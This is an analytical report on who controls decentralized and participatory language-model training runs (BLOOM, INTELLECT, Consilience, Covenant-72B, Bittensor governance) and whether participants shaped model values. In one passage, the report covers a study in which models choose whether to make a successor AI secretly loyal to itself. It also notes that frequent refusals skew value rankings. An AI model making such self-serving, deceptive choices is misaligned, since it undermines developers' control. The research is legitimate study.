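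An inference worker contributes text to post-training, but its owner doesn't write any of it. The model produces the answers, a reward rule determines which are good, and an answer that the owner had written by hand should fail the check. To change which answers the model learned to favor, someone would have to change the problems or the reward rule, and running an inference worker gives no access to either. BigScience's volunteers, by contrast, put their own judgment into the prompts they wrote for BLOOMZ.

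Prime Intellect reportedly returned to a central cluster for its next model, INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a newer version of the same reinforcement learning software and has a section on "Frontier GPU Infrastructure", which is consistent with the reports. But the paper doesn't establish that all the machines were in one place or that outsiders supplied none of them. If the reports are right, the model had no outside hardware contributors who could make decisions during the run.

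### Who made the decisions in five runs?

Lidin and colleagues classed INTELLECT-1 and Consilience as whitelisted. They were describing competitors, but the projects' own accounts broadly support the classification. Nous Research, which trained Consilience on Psyche, planned to start with what it called a permissioned test network and open it up later.

| Run | Who could join | Who chose the data | Who did the post-training | Who set the license | Vote for contributors |
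|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Providers admitted by Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, with help from Hugging Face | Prime Intellect and Arcee AI | Presumably Prime Intellect, which released the model | None known |
| INTELLECT-2 | Outsiders, to generate samples | Presumably Prime Intellect | Outsiders supplied samples; training workers updated the model | Presumably Prime Intellect | None known |
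| Consilience | Approved peers on a test network | Nous Research | Not part of the pretraining run | Unclear | None known |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who met the technical requirements | Covenant AI | Covenant AI | Covenant AI | None known |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone the Authorizer admitted, up to about 60 at a time | Pluralis Research | None known | Unclear | None known |

Machine owners decided whether to join, how much hardware to offer and when to stop. They were at most informed about the decisions that shape a model's values, and being informed is the lowest step on the scale of influence. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis published live dashboards where contributors could follow the training. Pluralis's dashboard also gave contributors a score and a rank.

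Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-1's mixture of training data at launch, so a compute provider who disliked it could stay away. But about 80 percent of the way through the run, the company changed the mixture. Jaghouar and colleagues report that it raised the share of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 55 to 80 percent, halved the share of code and dropped a mathematics dataset, because the model still predicted ordinary text much less well than code. A provider who had joined because of the mathematics dataset would have found it missing from the last fifth of the run. The report describes no consultation about the change.

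Nous Research's choices for Consilience had more to do with values. It wanted the model to represent "the entirety of the creative output of humanity", and avoided datasets designed mainly to raise test scores. It also planned to release a version without the usual final phase of training on selected text, because it thought that phase might limit the model's creativity. Yet Nous removed some of the less common languages from a multilingual collection in the corpus. It may have had good practical reasons, but a speaker of one of those languages who lent a processor to Consilience had no equivalent of BigScience's three-speaker rule.

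Psyche's "coordinator" is a program on the Solana blockchain, but people at Nous Research have decided what gets trained. The program keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random number that determines which data each machine gets. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that runs therefore happen with "no human intermediary", which is a fair description of how the work gets distributed. This could protect contributors from favoritism, and perhaps make a run harder to shut down. People at Nous chose the corpus and the design before the program distributed any work. The same announcement presented the move from Consilience to a set of new models, including a version of Nous's own Hermes series, as the company's decision.

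Contributors had even less influence over post-training. Covenant AI did it separately from the network, and kept only conversations with at least two messages and no examples of step-by-step reasoning models. For INTELLECT-1, the team ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning on sample answers and eight on pairs of better and worse answers, then merged the most useful results. It also trained the model to imitate the word probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta. Meta's choices in building Llama may well have influenced how INTELLECT-1 answers questions more than the wishes of nearly everyone who supplied its hardware did.

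Two of INTELLECT-1's hardware contributors, Hugging Face and Arcee AI, also helped shape the model. Elie Bakouch, a Hugging Face employee, helped put the training data together. Arcee AI's tools generated some of the post-training data and merged the resulting models, and three of its staff are among the report's authors. Both companies' influence more likely came from expertise that Prime Intellect wanted than from the processors they lent. The acknowledgements list them alongside kiteman and hecataeus, who also provided computing power but have no recorded part in decisions about the training data or post-training.

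## Can hardware contributors gain influence by leaving, holding tokens or forking?

Hardware contributors without a formal say, such as kiteman and hecataeus, could still stop contributing, move to another run, use tokens to buy influence, or copy the finished model and change it. Coordinators have a possible response to each.

### Leaving a run

Covenant-72B's peers could leave at any time, and low participation led Covenant AI to extend the schedule for their internal learning rate. This rate sets how far the weights move in each step, and developers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles. Lidin and colleagues report holding it flat for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or a little under a week) in the middle of the run before resuming the decline.

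Low participation changed the timetable and not the corpus because the company had fixed the amount of text and could let the finishing date slip:

rounds needed = target tokens / (contributors per round × tokens per contributor)

The main phase used 1.09 trillion tokens. At an average of 16.9 contributors per round, each training on 11.8 million tokens, that takes about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions. If half the contributors had left at the start, training on the same web text would have taken about 160 days. One peer's departure would probably not have delayed training, since the validator had spare peers to choose from.

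Contributors could gain more influence by threatening to leave together. Suppose the owners of 12 of the 17 peers tell Covenant AI that they will stop unless it adds Nigerian newspapers to the corpus. Unlike contributors who exit silently, in Hirschman's terms, they have told the company what they want. Their threat would be strongest early in the run, when the company has no useful model yet and changing the corpus can still make a large difference. It would also help if the company had a deadline, if few other people had eight B200s to spare, and if the newspapers were cheap to add.

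The reward system makes such a strike hard to sustain. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that Jacob Steeves founded in 2019 to pay people for AI work much as Bitcoin pays its miners, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task, rules and token. Miners, the people whose machines do the work, get 41 percent of the tokens a subnet issues to participants, according to Learn Bittensor, a documentation site for the network. That amount doesn't depend on the number of miners, so if half of them left, the others would earn about twice as much on average. Covenant AI could wait for the higher pay to attract replacements, rent processors itself or accept a later finish.

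INTELLECT-1, a whitelisted run, was probably more vulnerable to contributors leaving, because it had few nodes and Prime Intellect was slow to add new ones. Its contributors could also more easily have identified one another and agreed on a demand.

### Choosing between runs

Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* said that machines on the company's test network could join any run and that their owners could leave for better opportunities. LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* adds that machines can join or leave only at the start or end of an epoch, a group of training steps.

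Moving between runs gives contributors some influence if the runs differ in ways they care about. After Consilience, Nous Research announced that it would train several new models in parallel, so a hardware owner might have been able to support one and not another. But Nous had chosen all of them. If every run used web text with the less common languages removed, moving between runs would not help a speaker of one of those languages.

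Nous also wrote that any participant could train models on Psyche, but it didn't describe how outsiders could propose or start a run. It asked people who wanted to train a model together to get in touch. Psyche's code is open source, so a group with enough machines could presumably set up its own network, though that would require much more than lending a processor.

Little public evidence shows how contributors chose between runs. Nous's 2024 test run used machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and three other suppliers, and the company planned to screen Psyche's first contributors. At that stage, the decision about who joined a run was at least as much Nous's as the contributors'.

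Bittensor lets outsiders start a project and choose its data. Gaspar (2026) writes in *State of Bittensor* that the network has room for 128 subnets, and that a new subnet replaces the one with the lowest average token price, excluding subnets in their first four months. A newcomer can also buy an existing subnet from its owner. (Gaspar works for the crypto firm FalconX and discloses that he would benefit from more interest in Bittensor.) A peer who starts or buys a subnet becomes a coordinator and has to design a scoring system and attract miners, while the run the peer left continues as before.

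### A share of the money is not a vote

A financial claim entitles its holder to income or to something they can sell. A vote on the model would let them help decide its data, post-training or license. Company shares often carry both rights, but contributors to decentralized runs have mostly received only a financial claim or neither.

In an early announcement, Prime Intellect promised that anyone could contribute "compute, capital and code" to open models and share in their ownership and benefits. The last step of its plan was a protocol for collective ownership. But contributors to INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 have no known ownership rights or votes. The value of a share in INTELLECT-1 would also be unclear, since anyone can download the model for free.

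Psyche had a mining pool, and people were discussing contributions to it on Nous's forum in May 2025 (arcenio, 2025, reply in *Mining Pool Contributions*). It is unclear what contributors were entitled to in return, and contributions are not known to have come with a vote over Psyche's models.

Bittensor's miners have a more definite financial claim, because they receive tokens they can sell, but they have no vote as miners. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, there was "no on-chain voting" as of mid-2026. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, together called the Triumvirate, controlled changes to the network's software. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a future system in which 32 reviewers could block those changes.

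| Role | Share of new subnet tokens | Power in mid-2026 | Planned seats among the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 41% | None over a subnet's rules | None |
| Validators and their backers | 41% | Score the miners' work | 16, for the largest stakes |
| Subnet owner | 18% | Sets the task and how validators score it | 16, for owners of the highest-priced subnets |
| Triumvirate | None | Controls upgrades to the whole network | None, but must approve proposals first |

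Under the plan, a change takes effect unless at least 51 percent of the reviewers vote against it within a day or two. A miner could join the reviewers only by also becoming one of the largest stakeholders or subnet owners. The reviewers would vote on Bittensor's software, so even they would have no say in what text a subnet's model trains on.

The miners' financial claim isn't secure either. Gaspar reports that in April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning, or destroying, at least 99 percent of the tokens meant for miners. Burning reduces the number of tokens for sale and can support a subnet's price.

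### Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling a network that supposedly has no one in charge. Dare said Steeves had cut off new tokens to the company's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its own channels, deprecated its infrastructure and sold tokens to put pressure on it.

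Steeves denied most of this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he could not suspend token payments and had only sold some of his holdings, which affected the payments just as anyone else's trades would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he called honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

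BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. Gaspar writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of them, but Steeves's own denial doesn't settle whether they are true. Bittensor's documentation supports Dare's general complaint because it shows that one foundation's three keys control upgrades, but it does not establish that Steeves controls those keys.

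Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor is not in dispute. Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026) carried a statement from Astrid Intelligence, a London company, that a prominent subnet operator had left and sold much of its holdings. *The Bittensor Schism*, from TAO Daily, an outlet that covers Bittensor, puts the sale at about 37,000 TAO, the network's main token, then worth roughly $10 million. Covenant AI kept its team, research and models.

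Ordinary peers could leave too, but on much worse terms. They had no known vote on the departure. According to Gaspar, the tokens of Covenant AI's subnets fell by as much as 40 percent almost instantly, so peers that had kept their earnings in those tokens lost a good part of their savings. Gaspar also notes that miners may be anonymous, which would make it hard for the company to bring them to a new network.

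Four days later, according to TAO Daily, Steeves relaunched Covenant-72B's subnet as Teutonic, with a new mechanism and the aim of training a trillion-parameter model. The peers' owners had probably not chosen the new coordinator, rules or goal. They could work for the new coordinator, move to another subnet or switch off their machines.

Covenant AI's exit led to a rule change. TAO fell 15 percent within two hours, and the same evening Steeves announced that Bittensor would tie subnet ownership to locked tokens. This mainly addressed investors' fear that an owner might sell their holdings and disappear. It did not change the Triumvirate, which Dare had complained about.

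### Taking over a subnet

Before this change, a subnet's owner could stop managing it and keep collecting 18 percent of its new tokens, as Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains. Investors could not replace the owner. TAO Daily reports that Bittensor had planned to let token holders elect a subnet's managers but delayed this to give owners more control at first.

Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) sets out the replacement rule. Anyone can take over a subnet that is at least a year old by locking up enough of its tokens. A lock earns a score called conviction, which for a permanent lock grows as follows:

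conviction = m × (1 − e^(−t/43))

Here m is the number of locked tokens and t is the time in days. The challenger's conviction must be higher than anyone else's and exceed 18 percent of the eligible tokens, which are those in circulation minus any that the protocol owns or has burned. The owner's locked tokens count in full immediately.

Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives an invented example with 6 million eligible tokens, so the threshold is 1.08 million. Bob locks 1.2 million. His conviction is about 760,000 after 43 days and passes the threshold after about 100. Alice, the owner, has locked only 250,000, but she can see Bob's lock on the blockchain the whole time. If she locks just over 950,000 more before his conviction passes the threshold, she keeps the subnet.

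Bittensor estimated that the median cost of taking over a subnet, among the 88 old enough to be taken over, was 3,915 TAO, or about $1.1 million at the price in early May 2026. In all 88, the owner had more conviction than any challenger.

Peers could try to gain influence with the tokens they earn. If 17 peers divided the miners' 41 percent equally and never sold any, each would have about 2.4 percent of the subnet's tokens, ignoring other people's trades. Eight of them would have to lock nearly everything they had earned in support of a single account. Most peers presumably sell at least some of their tokens to pay for processors and electricity.

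If they succeeded, they could choose the corpus for the subnet's next run, which is the highest step on the scale of influence. But this power comes from owning tokens, so a fund that had never trained anything could buy it too, probably more easily.

### Forking the finished model

A contributor who dislikes a model can also fork it. Covenant AI released the final weights and some intermediate versions under the Apache License, so nobody needs its permission. But a fork requires suitable hardware, new training text and someone who knows how to train and test a model.

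Covenant-72B's peers are unusually well equipped to fork the model because each of them has already trained a full copy. At the speed of the original run, one peer could train the model on a billion tokens of Nigerian newspapers in about 28 hours. A fine-tuning stage of 14.8 billion tokens, the size of Covenant AI's own, would take about 17 days. Repeating the main pretraining phase with a different corpus would take three and a half years. A fork can therefore change what the model refuses and how it talks with a few weeks of training, but most of what the model learned will still come from text the coordinator picked.

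A fork starts from a copy of the weights, so the original model doesn't change. Covenant AI's version keeps its name, its download page and most likely its users, and the newspapers affect only people who choose the fork. Covenant AI could ignore the fork or, if the fork's license allowed, adopt its improvements.

Forking might give peers more leverage during a run. Each Covenant-72B peer had the current weights after every round, so a large group could in principle stop contributing and continue training separately on a different corpus. The group would need storage, a validator and another way to cover its costs, since it would lose the token rewards. But a fork would threaten the coordinator more than a delay would, because the coordinator would lose much of its hardware to a rival that already had the current weights. No group of peers is known to have tried this.

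### Models that nobody can copy

Some developers want to rule out forks altogether. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research argue that contributors cannot recover hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs if any participant can take the model and use it for free. The researchers want a model that people can use only through the network that trained it. The network could then charge for access and share the revenue with contributors.

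As in Pluralis's Agora system, each participant holds only one stage of the model. A patient participant could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, neighboring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out:

V → V × T and U → T⁻¹ × U

V is the last grid of weights in one stage, and U is the first in the next. T is a random grid of numbers that both stages discard after using it, and T⁻¹ reverses its effect. Suppose each grid were a single number. If V is 6 and U is 0.5, the two stages together multiply their input by 3. If T is 2, V becomes 12 and U becomes 0.25, and the result is still 3. But someone who combined the old V with the new U would get 1.5. A single number would be easy to guess, but in a model as wide as Covenant-72B, T would have about 67 million entries.

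Long and colleagues tested the method on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text virtually as well as before, and the method added only 1.6 percent to training time. An attacker who combined mismatched stages and repaired them with further training needed at least 60 percent of the tokens required to train a model from scratch. It is not yet clear whether these results hold for much larger models.

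Contributors who objected to such a model could not fork it. Long and colleagues note that the code and data can remain public, so they could inspect the corpus, but they would have to pay for most of the training again to get their own model. In return, contributors might receive a share of the revenue, which would give some value to Prime Intellect's old promise of collective ownership.

An unextractable model could also make a vote more powerful, because the people in charge could restrict a use or withdraw the model for everyone. BigScience, by contrast, could not stop anyone from misusing a downloaded copy of BLOOM. Long and colleagues' method keeps the weights from any single participant but doesn't determine who decides on restrictions or withdrawal. If the founding company kept those decisions for itself, contributors would have given up the ability to fork in exchange for money.

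## Did participation change the values the models express?

No published test of Covenant-72B's values is known, so anyone who wants to fork the model because of its values first has to find out what they are. BLOOM has had more testing, mostly for stereotypes and ability in different languages.

Showing that participation changed a model's values requires separate evidence that participants made decisions, that those decisions changed how the model behaves, and that the change was the one they wanted. For example, Yoruba speakers could add their language to a corpus and find that the model barely learned it.

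BigScience's records are adequate evidence that participants made decisions. To show that a decision changed the model, researchers would need two models that differ only in that decision. BigScience trained the full-size BLOOM only once, so nobody can compare it with a version trained on a corpus that Hugging Face chose alone. To show that participants got what they wanted, researchers would also need a record from before training of how participants wanted the model to behave. The ethical charter comes closest, but it mostly describes how members meant to work.

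### BLOOM's bias tests

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM on CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention. For example, "Women can't drive" expresses a stereotype, but the same sentence about men does not. The researchers prompted BLOOM to pick the more likely or realistic sentence in each pair. A model that always picked the stereotype would score 100, and one that picked each kind of sentence equally often would score 50.

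| Type of stereotype | Pairs | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 115 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Socioeconomic status | 196 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| Gender | 321 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Ethnicity or color | 460 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Nationality | 253 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| Disability | 66 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| All ten types | 1,677 | 49.8 | 50.6 |

Le Scao and colleagues take these scores to suggest that BLOOM has little bias, though they call the study preliminary. The scores are weak evidence of this, because they could also mean that BLOOM was unable to follow the prompt. The original version of CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences, so the model does not have to follow instructions. The adapted version requires the model to choose between them, and a model that chooses at random will score about 50. BLOOM's average accuracy was close to chance on most of the English comprehension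 tasks that the researchers gave it as written prompts.

The test also covers only two of BLOOM's 46 languages, both among the largest in the corpus. Le Scao and colleagues point out that researchers have very little material for measuring bias in other languages. The test does not measure bias in languages such as Basque and Yoruba, where the choices of a few volunteers mattered most.

Le Scao and colleagues also reproduce results from HELM, an outside benchmark that compared many models on English tasks. BLOOM was one of the best for fairness, which in HELM roughly means staying accurate when a text switches to another dialect or mentions another group. It was average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. BigScience's volunteers had taken care not to filter out minority dialects, which may have improved BLOOM's fairness. But the other models differed from BLOOM in many ways, and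 the toxicity result points in the opposite direction.

These tests measure how BLOOM treats groups of people, which is only part of what we usually mean by values. None of them measures the positions it expresses on moral or political questions such as abortion or immigration.

### Which languages BLOOM learned

The effect of participants' decisions is easier to see in BLOOM's languages. Le Scao and colleagues gave BLOOM one example when asking it to translate sentences, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. They compared it with M2M-100, a much smaller model made for translation.

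| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Bengali to English | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |

BLOOM was much better at understanding Swahili than at generating it, and could do almost nothing with Yoruba. Le Scao and colleagues suggest that the training corpus had too little text in both languages. (Their figure of under 50,000 tokens each can't be right, because the corpus had 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 of Yoruba.) Yoruba speakers could get their language into the corpus, but the resulting model could still barely handle it.

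BLOOM could also perform well in a language that BigScience had not included in the corpus. It translated Galician well, probably because Galician is so similar to Portuguese.

The researchers also tested how much grammar BLOOM had learned. They trained a simple classifier to detect features such as a plural subject from the numbers inside the model as it processed a sentence. Scores run from 0 to 1. The classifier scored 0.62 for Basque, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and 0.57 for French, compared with 0.44. For Yoruba it scored 0.36, below the 0.43 for random guessing. The grammatical features tested differ by language, so small differences in score between languages mean little.

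BLOOM seems to have learned Galician from Portuguese, but Basque has no known relatives, so the model could hardly have learned Basque grammar from French or Spanish. It must have learned it from Basque text, which speakers of the language had helped to collect and filter. This is probably the best evidence that a decision by BigScience participants changed the model in the way they wanted. But good Basque is a value only in the broad sense of what a model represents well. BLOOM could write Basque fluently and still express opinions that most Basque speakers dislike.

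### What BLOOMZ learned from the prompts

BLOOMZ, the instruction-following version of BLOOM, was developed from the more than 2,000 prompts that participants wrote at hackathons. For example, given a dataset of film reviews already labeled positive or negative, a participant could write a template that inserts a review, asks whether the reviewer liked the film, and turns the label into "yes" or "no". One template can convert thousands of reviews into training examples. The participant chooses the wording of the question, but the answer comes from the existing dataset.

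The prompts covered more than 170 datasets, and BigScience first used some of the prompts to train T0, a smaller English model. It later made xP3 for BLOOMZ, a multilingual collection that added tasks such as translation and covers 83 datasets and 16 kinds of task. Before fine-tuning, BLOOM's accuracy was close to chance at deciding whether one sentence follows from another and at working out whom a pronoun refers to. BLOOMZ did significantly better at both, even though its fine-tuning didn't include those tasks.

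BLOOMZ learned from the prompts how to do tasks such as summarizing an article or classifying a review, but not how to respond when someone asks for help harassing a colleague. The original collection excluded harmful content, so it probably contained few requests of that kind and few refusals. BigScience's participants put their rules against harassment only in the license.

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can still change a model's values unintentionally. Le Scao and colleagues report CrowS-Pairs results for BLOOM but not for BLOOMZ, so their tests can't show whether the prompts had this effect.

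### Does pretraining data still matter after post-training?

BigScience's participants had their greatest influence on the pretraining corpus. If post-training replaced the values a model learned in pretraining, most of that influence would disappear from any model people talk to.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral. Fine-tuning on sample answers changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. When one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all in the first tenth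 of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

Developers often follow this with preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With two popular datasets, this stage changed the models' positions very little. The better and worse answers in those datasets mostly differ in style and rarely disagree on the issue. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common method, DPO, changed the models' positions a lot.

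Bhatia and colleagues compared post-training methods and left the effect of pretraining to later research, so their result doesn't settle whether pretraining data matters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on nearly the same web text, varying only the content about AI, and then gave all of them identical post-training. One version's training text also included synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations.

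The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in scenarios such as designing a successor, which an AI could make loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to itself. The difference between the models persisted after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text picked the bad option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the additional documents.

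There are several reasons not to apply this result directly to BLOOM. The experiment was about how AI systems behave, not about politics or culture. For each scenario behind these figures, the researchers wrote thousands of documents that all made the same point, whereas BigScience's volunteers picked newspapers and archives that contradict one another. Before post-training, however, the effect was just as clear on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The amounts of text also differed. The synthetic documents' share of their corpus was about 37 times the share of BLOOM's corpus in all 21 Niger-Congo languages combined. The websites that participants named individually had more than twice the synthetic documents' share, which might be enough if the sites agreed about something, but local news sites are unlikely to.

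Later training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested a model that had received additional training on text expressing compassion for animals. The model scored 60 percent on a test of that attitude. After fine-tuning on general requests such as question answering and summarization, it scored 36 percent, but after fine-tuning on programming it scored 65 percent. BLOOMZ's prompts cover some of the same general tasks, so they may have weakened values that BLOOM had picked up from its corpus. The study was small, with one model and 30 English test questions, and the researchers work on making AI more compassionate to animals. They don't report a score for the model before its compassion training, so it is hard to tell how much of the compassion it lost had come from that training.

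Further fine-tuning can remove a preference altogether. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of a model on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' majority answers to survey questions. The most extreme versions sided almost entirely with one party. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version back to the middle. DPO left much more of the original preference in place.

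These results suggest that pretraining data can still affect a model's values after post-training, especially if much of the data expresses the same values. But whoever does the last round of fine-tuning can undo much of the effect, possibly without noticing. BigScience's data volunteers could influence the values BLOOM learned in pretraining, but anyone who later fine-tuned the model could change them.

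### Why different peers would produce the same model

No published test of values is known for INTELLECT-1, Consilience or Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues compare all three models on the same seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, INTELLECT-1 32.7 and Consilience 24.2. MMLU has four options per question, so Consilience did no better than chance, and a multiple-choice test of its values would probably be uninformative too.

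The peers' own values almost certainly had no effect on Covenant-72B, because the peers trained on text that Covenant AI had assigned. If every machine had been in Nigeria or in Norway, the run would have produced nearly the same model.

Lidin and colleagues make a similar argument about ability. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than two centrally trained models on some tests, and they think data and training methods explain this more than the decentralized infrastructure does. If so, data and training methods should also affect a model's values more than decentralized infrastructure does.

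The coordinator's choice of web text probably did have an effect. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on DCLM, which also supplied nearly all of Covenant-72B's text. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31 percent. With two options, 45 percent is close to random guessing. Covenant-72B is also ten times as large as their models, so it might behave differently. But the drop shows that choosing to leave DCLM unfiltered can affect a model's behavior.

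Tice and colleagues also found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. Covenant AI's special mixture at the end of pretraining was only a little over 1 percent of the total, but text added that late, and the people who choose it, may have more influence than that share suggests.

The chat data probably matters even more. Training on WildChat made Bhatia and colleagues' models neutral, and they think this is because the conversations came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. So when a company fine-tunes its model on another model's conversations, it can copy that model's caution along with its helpfulness. INTELLECT-1 was trained to imitate Meta's Llama, which could have transferred values even more directly. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of training passed political preferences from one model to another even when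 the text contained no explicit questions about opinions.

### When the public writes the rules

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used public input directly in post-training. About 1,000 American adults, selected to be roughly representative of the population, submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles. During training, the model criticized and revised its own answers according to these principles, then judged which of two answers followed them better.

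Anthropic also trained a model on the constitution its own staff had written, so this experiment has the comparison that BLOOM lacks. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's rules made a measurable but modest difference. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, but the two models reflected similar political views and did about equally well on language and math tests.

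Less bias fits the participants' wish for impartiality. But finding out whether the model did what they had asked for would require showing them answers from both models and asking which they preferred.

On the scale of influence, the participants in Collective Constitutional AI were consulted. Anthropic decided which statements had enough support, put them into the form the training needed, and decided what to do with the model. BigScience's data volunteers had more power over their part of the project, but Collective Constitutional AI is better evidence that outsiders changed a model's behavior, because its participants wrote rules about behavior and the developers used those rules at a stage that strongly affects it.

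Even if a coordinator used participants' answers in exact proportion to their numbers, the model could still underrepresent the minority. Liu and colleagues varied the share of training answers that matched one group's majority opinion, comparing groups by party, education and religion. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. For example, if 60 percent of the training answers matched the Democratic majority, the model's answers would match it on more than 60 percent of the questions where the parties differed. The exaggeration was smaller when the model reasoned before answering.

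Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that training a model to express one value could change its behavior on another. For example, participants who vote for more empathy might get a model that agrees with users too readily.

Even professional developers don't always get the values they intend. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Values related to safety became stronger during fine-tuning on sample answers and weaker during DPO. The researchers could partly predict the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, before training. A reliable version of this method would let people in participatory projects see how a dataset was likely to change the model before they voted on it, but the method is not reliable yet. *Where Do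 LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, calls the overall prediction results "somewhat inconclusive".

### Why comparing BLOOM with Covenant-72B would not settle the question

If BLOOM and Covenant-72B answered the same questionnaire differently, participation might not be the reason, because the two models differ in almost everything else too.

| | BLOOM | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
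| Year of the model's report | 2022 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 72 billion |
| Pretraining text | About 366 billion tokens | About 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 46, with English at 30 percent | Mostly English |
| Post-training | Task prompts, for BLOOMZ | Conversations |

Any of these could change the answers. Covenant-72B might give more careful answers about immigration because its fine-tuning data came from cautious chatbots that did not exist when BigScience trained BLOOM. BLOOM might give different answers in French and English because it was trained on much more French text. A researcher would also have to decide which versions to compare. The pretrained models may not be able to follow a questionnaire, and the fine-tuned ones were post-trained for very different purposes.

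Refusals also make the comparison harder. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested models with nearly 44,000 requests, each of which makes a model favor one of two values. For many models, the ranking of values largely followed how often the model refused. A model that refuses to help copy a film appears to favor intellectual property, but it may just refuse many kinds of requests. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning on conversations probably included some refusals, while BLOOMZ's task prompts probably included few, so BLOOMZ could look less principled for that reason alone.

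A better experiment would follow the design that Tice and colleagues used. Researchers could train two smaller models on the same amount of text in the same languages, one on sources that participants chose and the other on sources that a coordinator chose, then give both identical post-training. Before training, participants would write down how they wanted the model to answer a set of questions. Afterwards, they would judge both models' answers without knowing which model gave which. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Nobody is known to have run such an experiment on participants' choices.

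## What did each form cost, and who paid?

Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of their models, and BLOOM took more than 50 times as many. French taxpayers paid for BLOOM's processors. Most of the rest of its cost was salaries paid by Hugging Face and the unpaid labor of several hundred volunteers. Covenant-72B's peers supplied their own processors and earned tokens, so whoever bought the tokens probably paid much of the cost of those processors.

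### The bill for BLOOM

Le Scao and colleagues report that the final training run used 1,082,990 GPU-hours over about three and a half months, under a public grant from GENCI and IDRIS. Of the 416 A100 GPUs reserved for it, 384 were used for training and 32 were spares, because one or two failed every week. At an assumed commercial rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $2.2 million. The French state probably paid less, because it already owned the machine.

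The final training run caused only about 37 percent of the emissions from BigScience's work on Jean Zay. The rest came from things like test models and evaluation. If emissions are a fair guide to computing time, the whole project used around 2.9 million GPU-hours, most of them outside the final run. Anyone who budgeted for a similar model based on the length of its final run could run out of money before that run started.

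The final run used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. That averages 400 watts per GPU, exactly an A100's rated maximum, so the figure appears to have been calculated from specifications rather than metered. The electricity produced only 25 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent because France gets most of its power from nuclear plants. Training OPT, a Meta model of about the same size, used 324 megawatt-hours but produced 70 tons on a dirtier grid. Le Scao's team also counted 11 tons from manufacturing the equipment and 45 tons from the power it drew while idle, which brought the total to 81 tons.

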